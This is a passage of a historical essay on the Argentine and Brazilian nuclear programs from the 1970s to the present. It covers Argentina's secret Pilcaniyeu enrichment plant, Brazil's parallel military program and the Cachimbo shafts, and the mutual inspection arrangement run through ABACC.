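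Argentina paid heavily to avoid such conditions. Canada would have supplied a third power reactor and a heavy-water plant together for roughly what a German firm charged for the reactor alone. The junta bought the reactor, Atucha II, from Germany and the heavy-water plant from the Swiss company Sulzer. The Swiss government asked for safeguards only on the plant. The plant cost about $1 billion, three times CNEA's estimate, and did not produce heavy water until 1994. The junta clearly valued its freedom from inspection, but it could have wanted it for commercial independence as well as for a bomb.

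### The secret plant at Pilcaniyeu

CNEA officials proposed an enrichment plant in June 1978, three months after the American law passed, and approved it that August. They worked with INVAP, a technology company that CNEA and the province of Río Negro had set up two years earlier. The first laboratory was near the Andean town of Bariloche, and the plant was built at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet about 60 km away. One planning document described the site as isolated and ideal for "mysteriometry".

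The engineers chose gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas against membranes with extremely fine pores. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through slightly more often. As in South Africa's process, the gas has to go through many stages, which together form a cascade. The United States had published much of the theory but kept its plant designs secret, so the Argentines had to develop their own membranes, seals and cascade.

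The team produced its first gram of enriched uranium in February 1981, using twenty stages. The full-size test unit was much harder to get working. Eduardo Santos, who ran it, noted in January 1983 that it was "leaking like a sieve". In November the team ran sixty stages for eight days, hoping to reach 0.80% uranium-235, and got 0.781%, not far above the 0.711% found in natural uranium.

On 18 November 1983, the day that run ended, CNEA's head, Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, announced that Argentina had mastered enrichment. He said the finished plant would produce 500 kg of uranium a year at 20% enrichment by the end of 1985. That would contain 100 kg of uranium-235, four times the IAEA's "significant quantity". Argentina was still far from 20%, but the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) warned that a country able to reach that level has overcome most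 of the technical obstacles to weapons-grade uranium.

The military government was due to hand over power on 10 December. CIA analysts thought that nuclear officials had timed the announcement to persuade the incoming government to keep funding them. The analysts also believed the announcement had surprised that government, but Dunlap found that Castro Madero had told the president-elect, Raúl Alfonsín, a week earlier. The Argentine press was already celebrating the plant when Alfonsín took office.

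### Grounds for suspicion

The CIA's *Argentina* (1985) describes which of the main plants inspectors could enter:

| Plant | Under safeguards | Condition in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Atucha I and Embalse power reactors | Yes | Both in service |
| Arroyito heavy-water plant | Yes | Unfinished; Sulzer had stopped work over unpaid bills |
| Ezeiza reprocessing plant | No | Unfinished; late 1988 at the earliest |
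| Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant | No | Method shown to work; plant unfinished |

Argentina was working on both routes to fissile material, which few countries had tried. The Ezeiza plant was designed to separate 18 to 20 kg of plutonium a year, enough for two or three bombs. All the used fuel available to the plant came from reactors under safeguards, so Argentina would have had to break an agreement to use the plutonium in weapons. A planned research reactor, the RA-7, would have provided fuel free of that restriction. In 1984 CNEA disclosed plans for a laboratory to make plutonium metal.

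Argentina refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. It signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967 but did not ratify it until 1994, and for decades it insisted on the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Julio Carasales, a retired ambassador who had represented Argentina in disarmament talks, maintains in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (1999) that the government never had a weapons program and objected only to unequal rules. But he admits that it had no project for a peaceful explosion, "not even a serious idea". He thinks it probably wanted to be able to respond if Brazil exploded a device, in which case Argentina "would have no option but to do the same". So even by his account, the government probably kept open the option of building a bomb.

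Some officers may have worked on nuclear weapons. According to a 2006 report in the newspaper Clarín, which Dunlap summarises, a group of army engineers and physicists worked from 1980 to 1982 on designs for a laboratory to make plutonium metal and a neutron reflector, a part that helps a bomb explode more efficiently. They worked for General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta during the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas). The laboratory's main designer, Colonel Ricardo Rapacioli, described the work as military in a 1989 résumé.

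This is the most direct evidence of a weapons effort, and it contradicts Carasales's claim that the armed forces never had a nuclear program of their own. But it is weak evidence. Rapacioli wrote the résumé to support his promotion to general, so he had a reason to make the project sound important, and the group seems to have produced only designs. Dunlap is not quite consistent about how to interpret this evidence, since he refers to "early-stage weapons development programs" in both countries but also writes that neither government seriously pursued a bomb.

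The Condor-2, a ballistic missile developed within the air force, added to the suspicion. In *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), an exchange of letters with Carasales, the political scientist Aaron Karp calls such a missile the obvious companion to a nuclear weapons program. He asks why else the air force would have fought so hard to keep it. One answer is that armed services often defend their own expensive projects, as Sweden's air force did when it favored its new fighter over the bomb. Carasales says he never encountered a plan to put a nuclear warhead on the missile.

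### Grounds for doubt

CNEA needed enriched uranium to fuel its own research reactors and those it hoped to export, and slightly enriched fuel would make its power reactors more efficient. A secret memo from 1978 lists fuel as one purpose of the enrichment project, and a stronger position in international negotiations "in an area sensitive for national security" as another. That phrase is ambiguous, but the memo was internal, and its stated aims did not include a weapon.

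Alfonsín appointed a special commission to investigate CNEA. It concluded that there had been no intention to develop nuclear weapons, according to *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña* by Mallea, who, like Carasales, is an Argentine diplomat. The new government did not want to protect the junta's reputation, but it did want to reassure other countries.

American intelligence agencies became less worried over time. Their joint estimate of September 1982, *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falkland's Defeat*, published by the Wilson Center, found that the defeat had probably made the military want a weapons option more but left it less able to afford one. It expressed "great uncertainty" about what would follow. By 1984, according to the Wilson Center, the agencies had concluded that Argentina "does not have a program to develop or test nuclear explosives".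 The CIA wrote in 1985 that Argentina could be capable of developing weapons by 1990, but that it had no evidence that Argentina intended to do so. These judgments deserve some caution, because the enrichment plant had already been under way for five years when its announcement surprised the CIA.

In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) describes a disagreement over whether Argentina had a reason to want the bomb. Some scholars argue that Argentina and Brazil each built up nuclear technology as insurance against the other. Others argue that their mutual suspicion was never that strong, and that a shared dislike of the international rules drew them together. Spektor's evidence from declassified documents and interviews mostly supports the second view. He found plenty of mistrust but little sign that either country feared a bomb from the other enough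 to race for one.

Hymans (2009), in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, attributes Argentina's nuclear policy to national pride and disputes the conventional belief that its search for independence and refusal of treaties showed a desire for the bomb. In his account, Argentine leaders wanted equal standing with advanced countries but did not see Brazil as the kind of enemy that would make a bomb seem necessary. This explanation fits CNEA's habit of announcing its achievements and seeking export customers better than it fits the army's laboratory designs.

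Karp objects that critics should not have to find a signed order, since by that standard other countries could not have acted against North Korea in the early 1990s. Carasales replies that Karp would allow sanctions on the basis of rumor. Karp's point is reasonable as to how to treat a government whose aims are unclear, but it does not establish what Argentina's aims were.

The evidence fits Levite and Dalton's term "hedging" better than "weapons program". CNEA pursued the whole fuel cycle for independence, prestige and exports, and Argentina's leaders valued the weapons option that came with it. If the Clarín report is right, Galtieri also ordered a preliminary step toward a bomb. But there is no sign of a decision to build one, and when the junta fell Argentina had no working plant that could supply the fissile material.

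### Alfonsín: civilian control without inspectors

Alfonsín had campaigned against nuclear weapons research. Because CNEA already answered to the president, he could take charge of it directly, whereas Brazil's civilian leaders first had to bring rival military programs under control. He cut CNEA's budget and postponed a decision on three more power reactors. He also moved nuclear diplomacy from CNEA to a new office in the foreign ministry, where officials were more aware of how isolation was hurting the country.

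Alfonsín's authority had limits. In December 1983 he ostensibly cancelled the navy's submarine reactor project, but the CIA reported that it continued to receive money. In June 1985 INVAP was preparing to build what the CIA believed was a land-based prototype.

The change of regime made the program more open, but Alfonsín kept the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and did not accept full safeguards. His foreign minister criticised the NPT at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1984, and engineers spent the next two years fixing the plant's compressors. In 1987 Alfonsín showed the plant to Brazil's president.

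Lack of money did more to slow the program. CNEA's budget was cut by 30% in 1981, before the Falklands War. After the war, CNEA cancelled the RA-7, and the Embalse reactor stood idle for months because Argentina could not pay for repairs. Karp argues that shortages of money and foreign technology, not Alfonsín's opposition, held the program back in the 1980s. The delays at Ezeiza and Arroyito support his argument, since completing both plants remained an official goal. But the budget was partly a political choice. Many leaders of Alfonsín's Radical Party thought nuclear power received far too much money for a country in economic trouble.

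### Menem: credit, trade and the end of the Condor

Carlos Menem won the presidency in 1989 on a promise to control inflation. By then, Spektor writes, finance officials and some business interests saw the nuclear program as an obstacle to growth because it put off foreign investors. Menem considered privatising a large part of it.

Menem also aligned Argentina closely with the United States and sent a ship to the Gulf War. Carasales lists nine reasons for the change in nuclear policy and considers this alignment the most important. Menem wanted better relations with the West, and his officials expected these to bring nuclear technology, though Carasales thinks they were too optimistic. Protection was probably not the main attraction, since the Americans had helped Britain in the 1982 war.

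Menem's government accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, through agreements with Brazil and the IAEA, and gave up the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. It cancelled the Condor-2 in 1991 despite the air force's resistance. When Menem asked Congress to approve the NPT in 1994, the bitter debate many had expected did not happen. The two institutions most likely to object, CNEA and the armed forces, had lost much of their power.

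### What Argentina kept

Argentina gave up secrecy and the legal freedom to build a bomb, but it kept its nuclear industry. Atucha II began producing electricity in 2014, more than thirty years after the junta ordered it. Atucha I's operator shut it down in September 2024 for work to extend the reactor's life.

Argentina also continued its nuclear exports. It has built research reactors in Peru, Algeria and Egypt, and by 2013 INVAP was one of the world's five largest builders of them. In 1994 Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries whose rules had once restricted Argentina's purchases.

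Argentina also kept its knowledge of enrichment. Atucha I switched to fuel enriched to 0.85%, one of the uses that Castro Madero had announced in 1983. In 2010 the government said it would restart the Pilcaniyeu plant, this time under safeguards.

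## Brazil: the armed forces' parallel program and its closure

Brazil had two nuclear programs, whereas a single commission ran nearly all of Argentina's nuclear work. Brazil's government publicly bought reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany under IAEA safeguards. From 1979 the armed forces also worked in secret on technology the Germans would not supply, and the army, navy and air force each had its own laboratories. The air force drilled shafts that looked like a nuclear test site, though no Brazilian president is known to have approved a bomb. Civilian leaders did not take firm control until five years after military rule ended.

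### The agreement with West Germany

Brazil's military government decided in 1967 to master every stage of making nuclear fuel. Four years later it ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse, and the United States guaranteed a supply of enriched uranium to run it. In 1974 American enrichment plants could not meet demand, and the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the guarantee. The price of oil had just tripled, and Brazil imported about four times as much oil as it produced.

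The government said it needed nuclear power because of the oil crisis. The physicist José Goldemberg, later a minister, thinks the crisis was only a cover, according to *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope*, a 2014 Carnegie Endowment study by Togzhan Kassenova. The 1967 decision came six years before the crisis, which partly supports his view.

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)* calls it the largest transfer of technology ever from an industrialized to an industrializing country. The United States tried to stop the sale of the sensitive technology, and the Soviet Union also objected. In 1976 Brazil and West Germany accepted IAEA safeguards on everything built under the agreement. But the Brazilian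 diplomat who ran the new state nuclear company pointed out that those safeguards did not cover nuclear work that Brazil did on its own.

Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but the West German government replied that the technology belonged to Urenco, the enrichment consortium it shared with Britain and the Netherlands. West Germany offered the "jet nozzle" instead. This works much like South Africa's method, except that the gas shoots along a tiny curved groove instead of spiralling through a tube. The gas has to go through about 500 stages to reach 3% uranium-235.

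Nobody had tried the jet nozzle on an industrial scale, and it used even more electricity than gaseous diffusion, the method Argentina chose. The government had negotiated in secret and left out most of the country's physicists, many of whom complained in a Senate inquiry that began in 1978. Critics asked whether Brazil was buying a technology or paying for a German research project. The physicist Luiz Pinguelli Rosa argued that Brazil had enough hydroelectric power to do without nuclear energy until 2010.

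The agreement also did not cover the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants need. West Germany would not transfer it, and France and Britain would sell it only if Brazil accepted safeguards on all its nuclear work.

### Three services, three projects

A secret memorandum of June 1979, which Patti found in the foreign ministry's archive, reports that the government had decided to develop hexafluoride production at home, outside safeguards. The work soon expanded, and another secret memorandum, written in February 1985 in the last weeks of military rule, listed submarine propulsion and "the production of nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among the program's aims. Brazilians call this the parallel program, although many who worked on it prefer "autonomous".

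| Body | Main work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Centrifuges; a reactor for submarines | Enriched uranium from 1982 |
| Air force | Enrichment with lasers; reported work on explosives and a test site | No working enrichment plant |
| Army | A graphite reactor, which could have produced plutonium | Never completed |
| IPEN, a civilian research institute in São Paulo | Uranium hexafluoride; research on reprocessing | Hexafluoride by the early 1980s |

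Each armed service had its own laboratories, staff and budget, although the program was formally centralised. Spektor attributes this separation to competition for scarce money and finds no strategic plan behind it. President João Figueiredo approved the program, and the National Security Council and the nuclear energy commission, CNEN, coordinated it. In 1981 the head of CNEN opened a series of bank accounts to channel money to the secret projects.

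This arrangement complicates the idea that centralised state control makes a weapons program easier to stop. Archival research by Spektor and others suggests that groups within the air force offered Brazil's leaders the option of building a weapon at least three times and never received approval. The air force could keep preparing even without permission to build a weapon, whereas in South Africa a refusal from the head of government would have stopped the work, because the agencies that made the uranium and the bombs both answered to him.

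But the division also made a bomb harder to build. The navy, which had the only enrichment method that worked, argued against weapons. The air force wanted explosives but had no fissile material for them. An officer who wanted a bomb would have needed a rival service's cooperation, which only the president could have ordered.

### Why the navy prevailed

In 1978 the navy asked Othon Luiz Pinheiro da Silva, an officer who had just studied nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether Brazil could build a nuclear-powered submarine. He proposed mastering the fuel cycle first and then building a test reactor on land. The navy ministry adopted the submarine as a goal that December.

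The navy gave up on the jet nozzle and built centrifuges based on a Soviet design, relying on published information and on Brazilians trained abroad or in the official program. It had two centrifuges by 1981, first enriched uranium in September 1982, and had nine centrifuges by 1984. João Roberto Martins Filho, a defense scholar quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the navy hurried because it sensed that military rule was ending.

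The navy also benefited from having no technical university of its own, because it recruited experts from four civilian institutions instead, as Dunlap recounts. The army and air force had their own universities and worked largely apart from civilian specialists. The navy's portion of the program employed only 60 engineers and 120 technicians. A later head of CNEN said the parallel program hired and trained more than 3,000 people, a figure that probably covers all the projects.

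A submarine also gave the navy a reason other than a bomb to enrich uranium. Spektor writes that the navy presented the project as a way to develop technology that Brazilian industry could use. This would have appealed to officers who mainly wanted prestige. Michael Barletta, who interviewed dozens of participants, concluded that many officers saw nuclear technology as a sign of great-power status and had no particular plan to use it as a weapon. The 1985 memorandum even mentioned sharing the technology with other Latin American countries, which would be unusual for a secret bomb program.

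The 1982 war between Argentina and Britain probably strengthened the navy's case. A British nuclear-powered submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, and the United States backed Britain despite its defense treaty with Latin American countries. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of nuclear inspection in the region, Brazil and Argentina then worried less about each other and more about threats from outside the continent. The navy had chosen its goal more than three years before the war, so the war did not cause the program. But the war made an American security guarantee an unlikely explanation for Brazil's restraint.

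The navy's two plants could have been used to make weapons-grade uranium, but the Carnegie Endowment (2004) reports that neither is believed to have made any. By 1987 the navy's laboratory at IPEN had made several kilograms of uranium enriched to only 1.2%.

### The shafts at Cachimbo

From 1981 the air force studied the rock and groundwater at a base in the Cachimbo hills, in a remote part of the Amazon, and then drilled deep shafts there. Brazilian newspapers revealed the shafts in 1986 and reported that they were for either a nuclear test or nuclear waste. The government kept denying that it had a test site until 1990.

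On 18 September 1990 President Fernando Collor flew to Cachimbo with photographers, officials and the heads of the three armed services. He threw a shovelful of material into a hole about 1.2 meters wide and 320 meters deep. The New York Times reported that the material was cement, but a participant told journalist Mark Hibbs it was lime. Accounts also differ on whether the site had two shafts or three. Collor's officials said he had discovered and stopped a secret military project to build a bomb.

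*Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (Hibbs, Arms Control Wonk, 2014) draws on interviews with several people who had been in or around the program. They said officials who inspected the shafts had found them useless for a nuclear test. The shafts were not vertical, had water at the bottom and contained no cables for instruments. A former official called them "in effect, a hoax" and said some officers had drilled them to show progress and get more government money.

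The state of the shafts is good evidence that the air force was nowhere near ready for a test, but weaker evidence that nobody intended one. South Africa also dug its shafts before it had any highly enriched uranium, and a country would have little reason to install cables years before it had a device. Even under the hoax explanation, the air force wanted money to develop nuclear explosives and thought a test shaft would help to get it.

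No known document orders or schedules a test, or shows that Brazil had a device to explode. The New York Times reported that Collor had received a 50-page classified report on the bomb project, but the report has never surfaced, and some people around his government thought it was only a rumor. The written record is incomplete. José Luiz de Santana Carvalho, who took over CNEN in 1990, wrote that all its sensitive documents on the weapons program disappeared the night before he started. Officials intercepted a few of them, which remain classified.

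As early as 1967, the government had commissioned a study of whether Brazil could build a bomb, according to Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (1999). Goldemberg, who became Collor's science minister, believed that the air force's research center near São Paulo would have designed the device. A government adviser told Hibbs that a secret project had existed, but only "at a very preliminary stage".

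The Brazilian Physical Society concluded that the navy's plant could enrich uranium to 90% and that a bomb might be only a month away. A month would be plausible if Brazil already had highly enriched uranium and a finished bomb design, but there is no public evidence that it had either.

### Why Sarney did not confront the military

Military rule ended in March 1985, but the parallel program continued. The president-elect, Tancredo Neves, had promised to work toward mutual inspections with Argentina, but he died before taking office. His replacement, José Sarney, did not support the idea and approved all the existing secret projects. Barletta thinks Sarney may have gone along with the military without much enthusiasm.

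Sarney was in a weak position. Neves had won an indirect election, so Sarney became president without a popular vote of his own. The Brazilian armed forces also still had a great deal of power. They had managed their own withdrawal from government, whereas Argentina's had lost a war. A commission that Sarney appointed in 1985 advised the government to keep supporting enrichment research. In September 1987 he announced that the navy had enriched uranium, which ended some of the secrecy but also presented the program as a national achievement.

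Congress had more success in limiting the program. The 1988 constitution states that nuclear activity in Brazil "shall only be admitted for peaceful purposes" and requires Congress to approve it. The word "peaceful" left a possible loophole, since the 1985 memorandum had also described the planned explosives as peaceful. The approval requirement was harder to avoid, because the president and the military could no longer legally authorize a secret program on their own.

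Sarney also merged the secret and official programs under a reorganized CNEN that reported directly to him, a step Doyle attributes to pressure from Congress. Patti dates the end of the secret program to this merger, in 1989. The merger gave civilians formal authority over the program, but some officers continued to act independently. The air force restarted its laser enrichment work toward the end of the decade, and the services were still seeking money for their own nuclear projects.

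### What Collor ended and what he kept

In December 1989, Collor won Brazil's first direct presidential election in 29 years. Soon afterward the military asked him to support its nuclear project, as it had asked Sarney, and he refused. He could not have been as surprised by Cachimbo as his aides suggested, since newspapers had reported on the shafts four years earlier and he had been discussing nuclear matters with the military for months.

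The ceremony was still useful to Collor. It forced the service chiefs to watch in public while a civilian closed one of their projects. It also helped reassure foreign governments and investors while Brazil was struggling with hyperinflation. His government wanted to buy American supercomputers, for example, and sent Goldemberg and another minister to Washington to overcome opposition in Congress. The sale eventually went ahead.

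A few days after visiting Cachimbo, Collor told the United Nations that Brazil would give up even peaceful nuclear explosions. The pledge had more practical effect than filling the flooded shaft there, because it removed the army and air force's justification for their work. The joint declaration with Argentina followed in November.

Collor kept the navy's program but cut its budget. He chose Admiral Mario César Flores, one of the submarine's main supporters, as navy minister, and the Carnegie Endowment credits this appointment with securing enough money for the project to survive. Collor therefore stopped the work of the two services that had been interested in explosives and had achieved little, while the navy, which could enrich uranium, continued its program.

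Brazil's change of regime helped to end the parallel program, but only after a delay. The generals had not approved a bomb, but work that might have led to one continued under the first civilian president. Collor had a popular mandate and an economic reason to act, and the constitution limited nuclear activity.

### Resende and the nuclear submarine

Brazil now uses the navy's centrifuges to make fuel for its power reactors. The state nuclear company began building an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, in 2004. That year Brazil said it had to protect commercial secrets and would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, which it had partly hidden behind panels. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant without seeing the machines, but seeing them makes it easier to check that nobody has added hidden pipes or changed the layout. Brazil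 has also refused to sign an additional protocol.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the submarine project. In 2007 he promised it about $63 million a year for eight years. In 2008 Brazil signed an agreement under which France would help build four conventional submarines and the non-nuclear parts of a nuclear-powered one. Lula came from the left and had no military background, so his support made the project respectable to people who had associated it with the dictatorship.

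In 2011 the government expected to have the nuclear-powered submarine, the Álvaro Alberto, by 2023, but the navy now expects to launch it in 2037, almost sixty years after adopting the goal of building one. It is to carry conventional weapons and run on uranium enriched to no more than about 20%, well below the level in most earlier submarine fuel.

The NPT allows members to use nuclear reactors in warships, but inspectors cannot easily check fuel inside a submarine that is at sea for months, and a navy will not want to reveal where the vessel is or how its reactor works. A state could in theory claim that uranium was in a submarine while using it for a bomb. Brazil's safeguards agreement therefore provides for special procedures on naval fuel, which Brazil began discussing with the IAEA in 2022. No country without nuclear weapons has yet operated a nuclear-powered submarine, so the result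 could set a precedent for others, including Australia.

Some Brazilian politicians have continued to see advantages in a bomb. In 2009 the vice president, José Alencar, said that nuclear weapons could deter attack and bring Brazil more "respectability". His remarks caused unease in Argentina, although other Brazilian officials dismissed them. The same year, the IAEA asked about an army researcher's doctoral thesis, which described the physics of nuclear explosions in detail. The defense minister, Nelson Jobim, replied that Brazil would hardly have allowed the thesis to be published if the country had a secret program. To build a bomb legally, Brazil would now have to amend its constitution, leave the NPT and end its agreements with Argentina.

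## Argentina and Brazil: the agreement to inspect each other

By 1990 the elected presidents of Argentina and Brazil had rejected nuclear weapons, but both countries could still enrich uranium. Neither could prove on its own that its plants would serve only peaceful purposes. In 1991 they agreed that each country's experts would inspect the other's nuclear material. The cooperation that led to this agreement began under military rule, after the two governments settled a dispute about dams.

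### Cooperation between military governments

From the late 1960s Argentina and Brazil argued over the Paraná river. Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, a few kilometers upstream from Argentina. The Argentines feared it would leave too little water for Corpus, a dam they planned to build with Paraguay further downstream. The dispute spread to the United Nations, where the Argentine and Brazilian delegations clashed regularly.

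Nuclear specialists stayed in contact during the dispute. Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha power plant, received Brazilian visitors in 1973 and 1974. He told them that working together would help answer foreign accusations that either country wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister made a similar case to President Ernesto Geisel. According to *A verification cotton” between crystals*, Geisel wrote on the memorandum that cooperation was possible only "after the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, found that officials tried and failed four times between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement.

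Foreigners had also suggested inspections. In 1974, while West Germany was preparing to sell reactors to Brazil, the German diplomat Werner Ungerer proposed a South American inspection agency called SUDATOM, with Brazil and Argentina as its first members. He modeled it on Euratom, the European organization that applies nuclear safeguards. The agency would have made it easier for West Germany to justify selling sensitive technology to countries outside the NPT, but the Brazilians were not convinced.

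In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed that Argentina and Brazil give up nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants without joining the treaty. Brazil dismissed this as one citizen's idea, and President Carter's administration was skeptical. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the plan, partly because it might ease the dispute with Canada over safeguards. Findley's influence is uncertain, but Argentine officials made similar proposals to Brazil several times in the following years. American officials later supported mutual inspection, and the US government helped pay to train inspectors from both countries.

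The dam dispute ended on 19 October 1979, when Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. João Figueiredo, the general who had become Brazil's president that year, had lived in Argentina as a child while his family was in exile, and he had promised to settle the matter within a year. In May 1980 he became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla, the Argentine president, signed an agreement to exchange nuclear information, materials and products. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) points out that neither government promised to give up a possible route to nuclear weapons. Both were secretly developing enrichment at the time.

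The generals had practical reasons to cooperate. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978, and Brazil had growing foreign debts and rising inflation. Both governments resented a 1978 American law that restricted nuclear exports to them. The heads of their nuclear commissions also knew each other well from the IAEA's governing board.

When Argentina went to war with Britain in 1982, Brazil stayed officially neutral but took over Argentina's consular work in Britain, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. By 1984, according to Spektor, Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

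The secret plant at Pilcaniyeu tested relations harder. Argentina told Brazil about the plant by presidential letter shortly before announcing it in November 1983. Brazilian officials were surprised, but a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that the supply could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Five months later Brazil's foreign ministry informally proposed a joint promise to give up nuclear explosions. Argentina accepted, but the ministry could not win support from the rest of the Brazilian government and had to withdraw the offer.

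### What elected governments added

The two countries were thus already exchanging nuclear technology and sharing some of their secrets before both had civilian governments. The agreements on inspection came later:

| Date | Step | Government in Argentina | Government in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Settlement of the dam dispute | Military | Military |
| May 1980 | Nuclear cooperation agreement | Military | Military |
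| November 1985 | Iguaçu declaration; joint working group | Elected | Civilian |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | Elected | Civilian |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits the Brazilian navy's plant at Iperó | Elected | Civilian |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits the Ezeiza reprocessing plant | Elected | Civilian |
| November 1990 | Common nuclear policy | Elected | Elected |
| July 1991 | Guadalajara agreement, which created ABACC | Elected | Elected |
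| December 1991 | Four-party agreement with the IAEA | Elected | Elected |

Argentina took the initiative in May 1985, when Alfonsín's foreign ministry proposed that the two countries inspect each other and give up peaceful nuclear explosions. The documents in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* show that the ministry wanted to reassure both sides, protect their industrial secrets and bring their nuclear industries closer together. Brazilian diplomats saw another motive. Ambassador Rubens Barbosa wrote that a regional system would make Argentina's uninspected plants look more legitimate.

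Two incidents that year showed that suspicion remained. Brazilian newspapers reported that the army minister favored building a bomb, and Argentina's ambassador asked to see the foreign minister about it. On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane on its way to Chile left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

Alfonsín and Sarney met for the first time that November at Foz do Iguaçu, a Brazilian town on the border. Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney right away, which showed Brazilians that the old dispute was over. Argentina again proposed a system of mutual safeguards, but Brazil would accept only a working group. Sarney depended too much on the armed forces to open their plants to inspection, and Argentine officials decided to be patient.

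The Argentines were also patient in August 1986, when a Brazilian newspaper revealed the shafts at Cachimbo. Brazil gave Argentina an unofficial note saying that the holes were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who was then in charge of nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, recalled, "We did not ask for more than that." They had reason to doubt the explanation, but they did not want to put the talks at risk.

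Instead, Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Two months after that visit, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with advance word that Brazil could enrich uranium too. Ricupero thought Brazil's ability to do so made inspections easier to accept, because it was "as if we had tied the game." The head of Brazil's nuclear commission advised Sarney against showing Alfonsín the plant at Iperó, fearing that this would lead to demands to reveal more. Sarney went ahead, and during Alfonsín's visit the two presidents made the working group a permanent committee that would meet every 120 days.

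The presidents' plant visits ended some of the secrecy and let both presidents show their authority over their nuclear agencies, but a president touring a plant cannot tell whether any uranium is missing. Meanwhile, technical experts from the two countries met every month to work out a common method for counting nuclear material.

Menem and Collor went further than their predecessors, although some foreign observers had feared that the two, who came from opposition parties, would abandon these talks. In November 1990 they adopted a common accounting system with mutual inspections, agreed to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA and promised to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, fully into force. In the Guadalajara agreement of July 1991 they renounced all nuclear explosives, because "no technical distinction" was possible between peaceful and military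 ones.

Elected leaders therefore deserve most of the credit for inspections, but civilian rule alone was not enough. Sarney put off Argentina's proposal for the rest of his term, and Brazil accepted it only under a later president who had more authority over the armed forces.

### Rivals or partners against outside pressure?

Scholars who disagree about how much the two countries feared each other also explain this agreement differently. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan see a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other and leave both less safe. They argue that Argentina lost ground in the 1980s through war and economic decline, and sought an agreement because a stronger Brazil might otherwise have gone ahead without any commitments.

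James Doyle and John Redick are among those who put more weight on foreign pressure. If Argentina and Brazil could vouch for each other, other governments would have less reason to demand that they join the NPT.

Mallea and colleagues tested these explanations at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where they questioned seven retired officials for three days about newly released documents. They concluded that Argentina and Brazil were not in a security dilemma, mainly because the announcements about enrichment and the discovery at Cachimbo did not set off an arms race. They also found that trust between individual presidents, diplomats and scientists helped to limit the damage.

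This testimony has weaknesses. The editors noticed that the witnesses tended to describe cooperation as smoother than the documents showed. All the Brazilian witnesses were diplomats, so nobody from the armed services that ran the parallel program was there to explain how the military had viewed Argentina. Intelligence agencies in both countries warned at the time of a dangerous rivalry, and the flight over Pilcaniyeu suggests that some Brazilian officers were worried.

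The dates support the editors, however. Brazil's navy first enriched uranium in September 1982, more than a year before Argentina announced that it could do so. The announcement may have made the Brazilians work faster, but it did not cause their program.

Both countries also had little to fear from each other yet, since neither could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge that Brazil might have reacted differently to a large Argentine enrichment plant. The agreement is therefore better evidence that two cautious neighbors can avoid an arms race than that inspections can end one.

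### How ABACC works

The Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. It keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in both countries and sends inspectors to check them. A commission with two members from each country oversees its work, and one Argentine and one Brazilian secretary run the agency with a small staff.

Most ABACC inspectors have other jobs, usually at nuclear facilities. Each country's nuclear authorities recommend engineers and technicians, who work for ABACC only during an inspection. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Sonia Fernández Moreno, a senior Argentine official at ABACC, told Dunlap that these inspectors know the details of every plant they visit, whereas IAEA inspectors may not.

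The agency has no laboratories of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyze a Brazilian sample, or the reverse. Inspectors focus most on Brazil's centrifuge plants and on Argentina's natural-uranium reactors and fuel factories.

Dunlap gives figures for 2020:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Facilities covered | 51 in Argentina, 26 in Brazil |
| Inspections | 114 |
| Inspectors' working time | 889 person-days |
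| Extra visits to check plant designs | 70 |
| Measurements that left the material intact | 650 |
| Samples taken to test for uranium-235 | 34 |
| Approximate annual budget | $5 million, shared equally |

This is about three inspections for every two facilities. The inspection agency is small, partly because Argentina and Brazil lend it people and laboratories.

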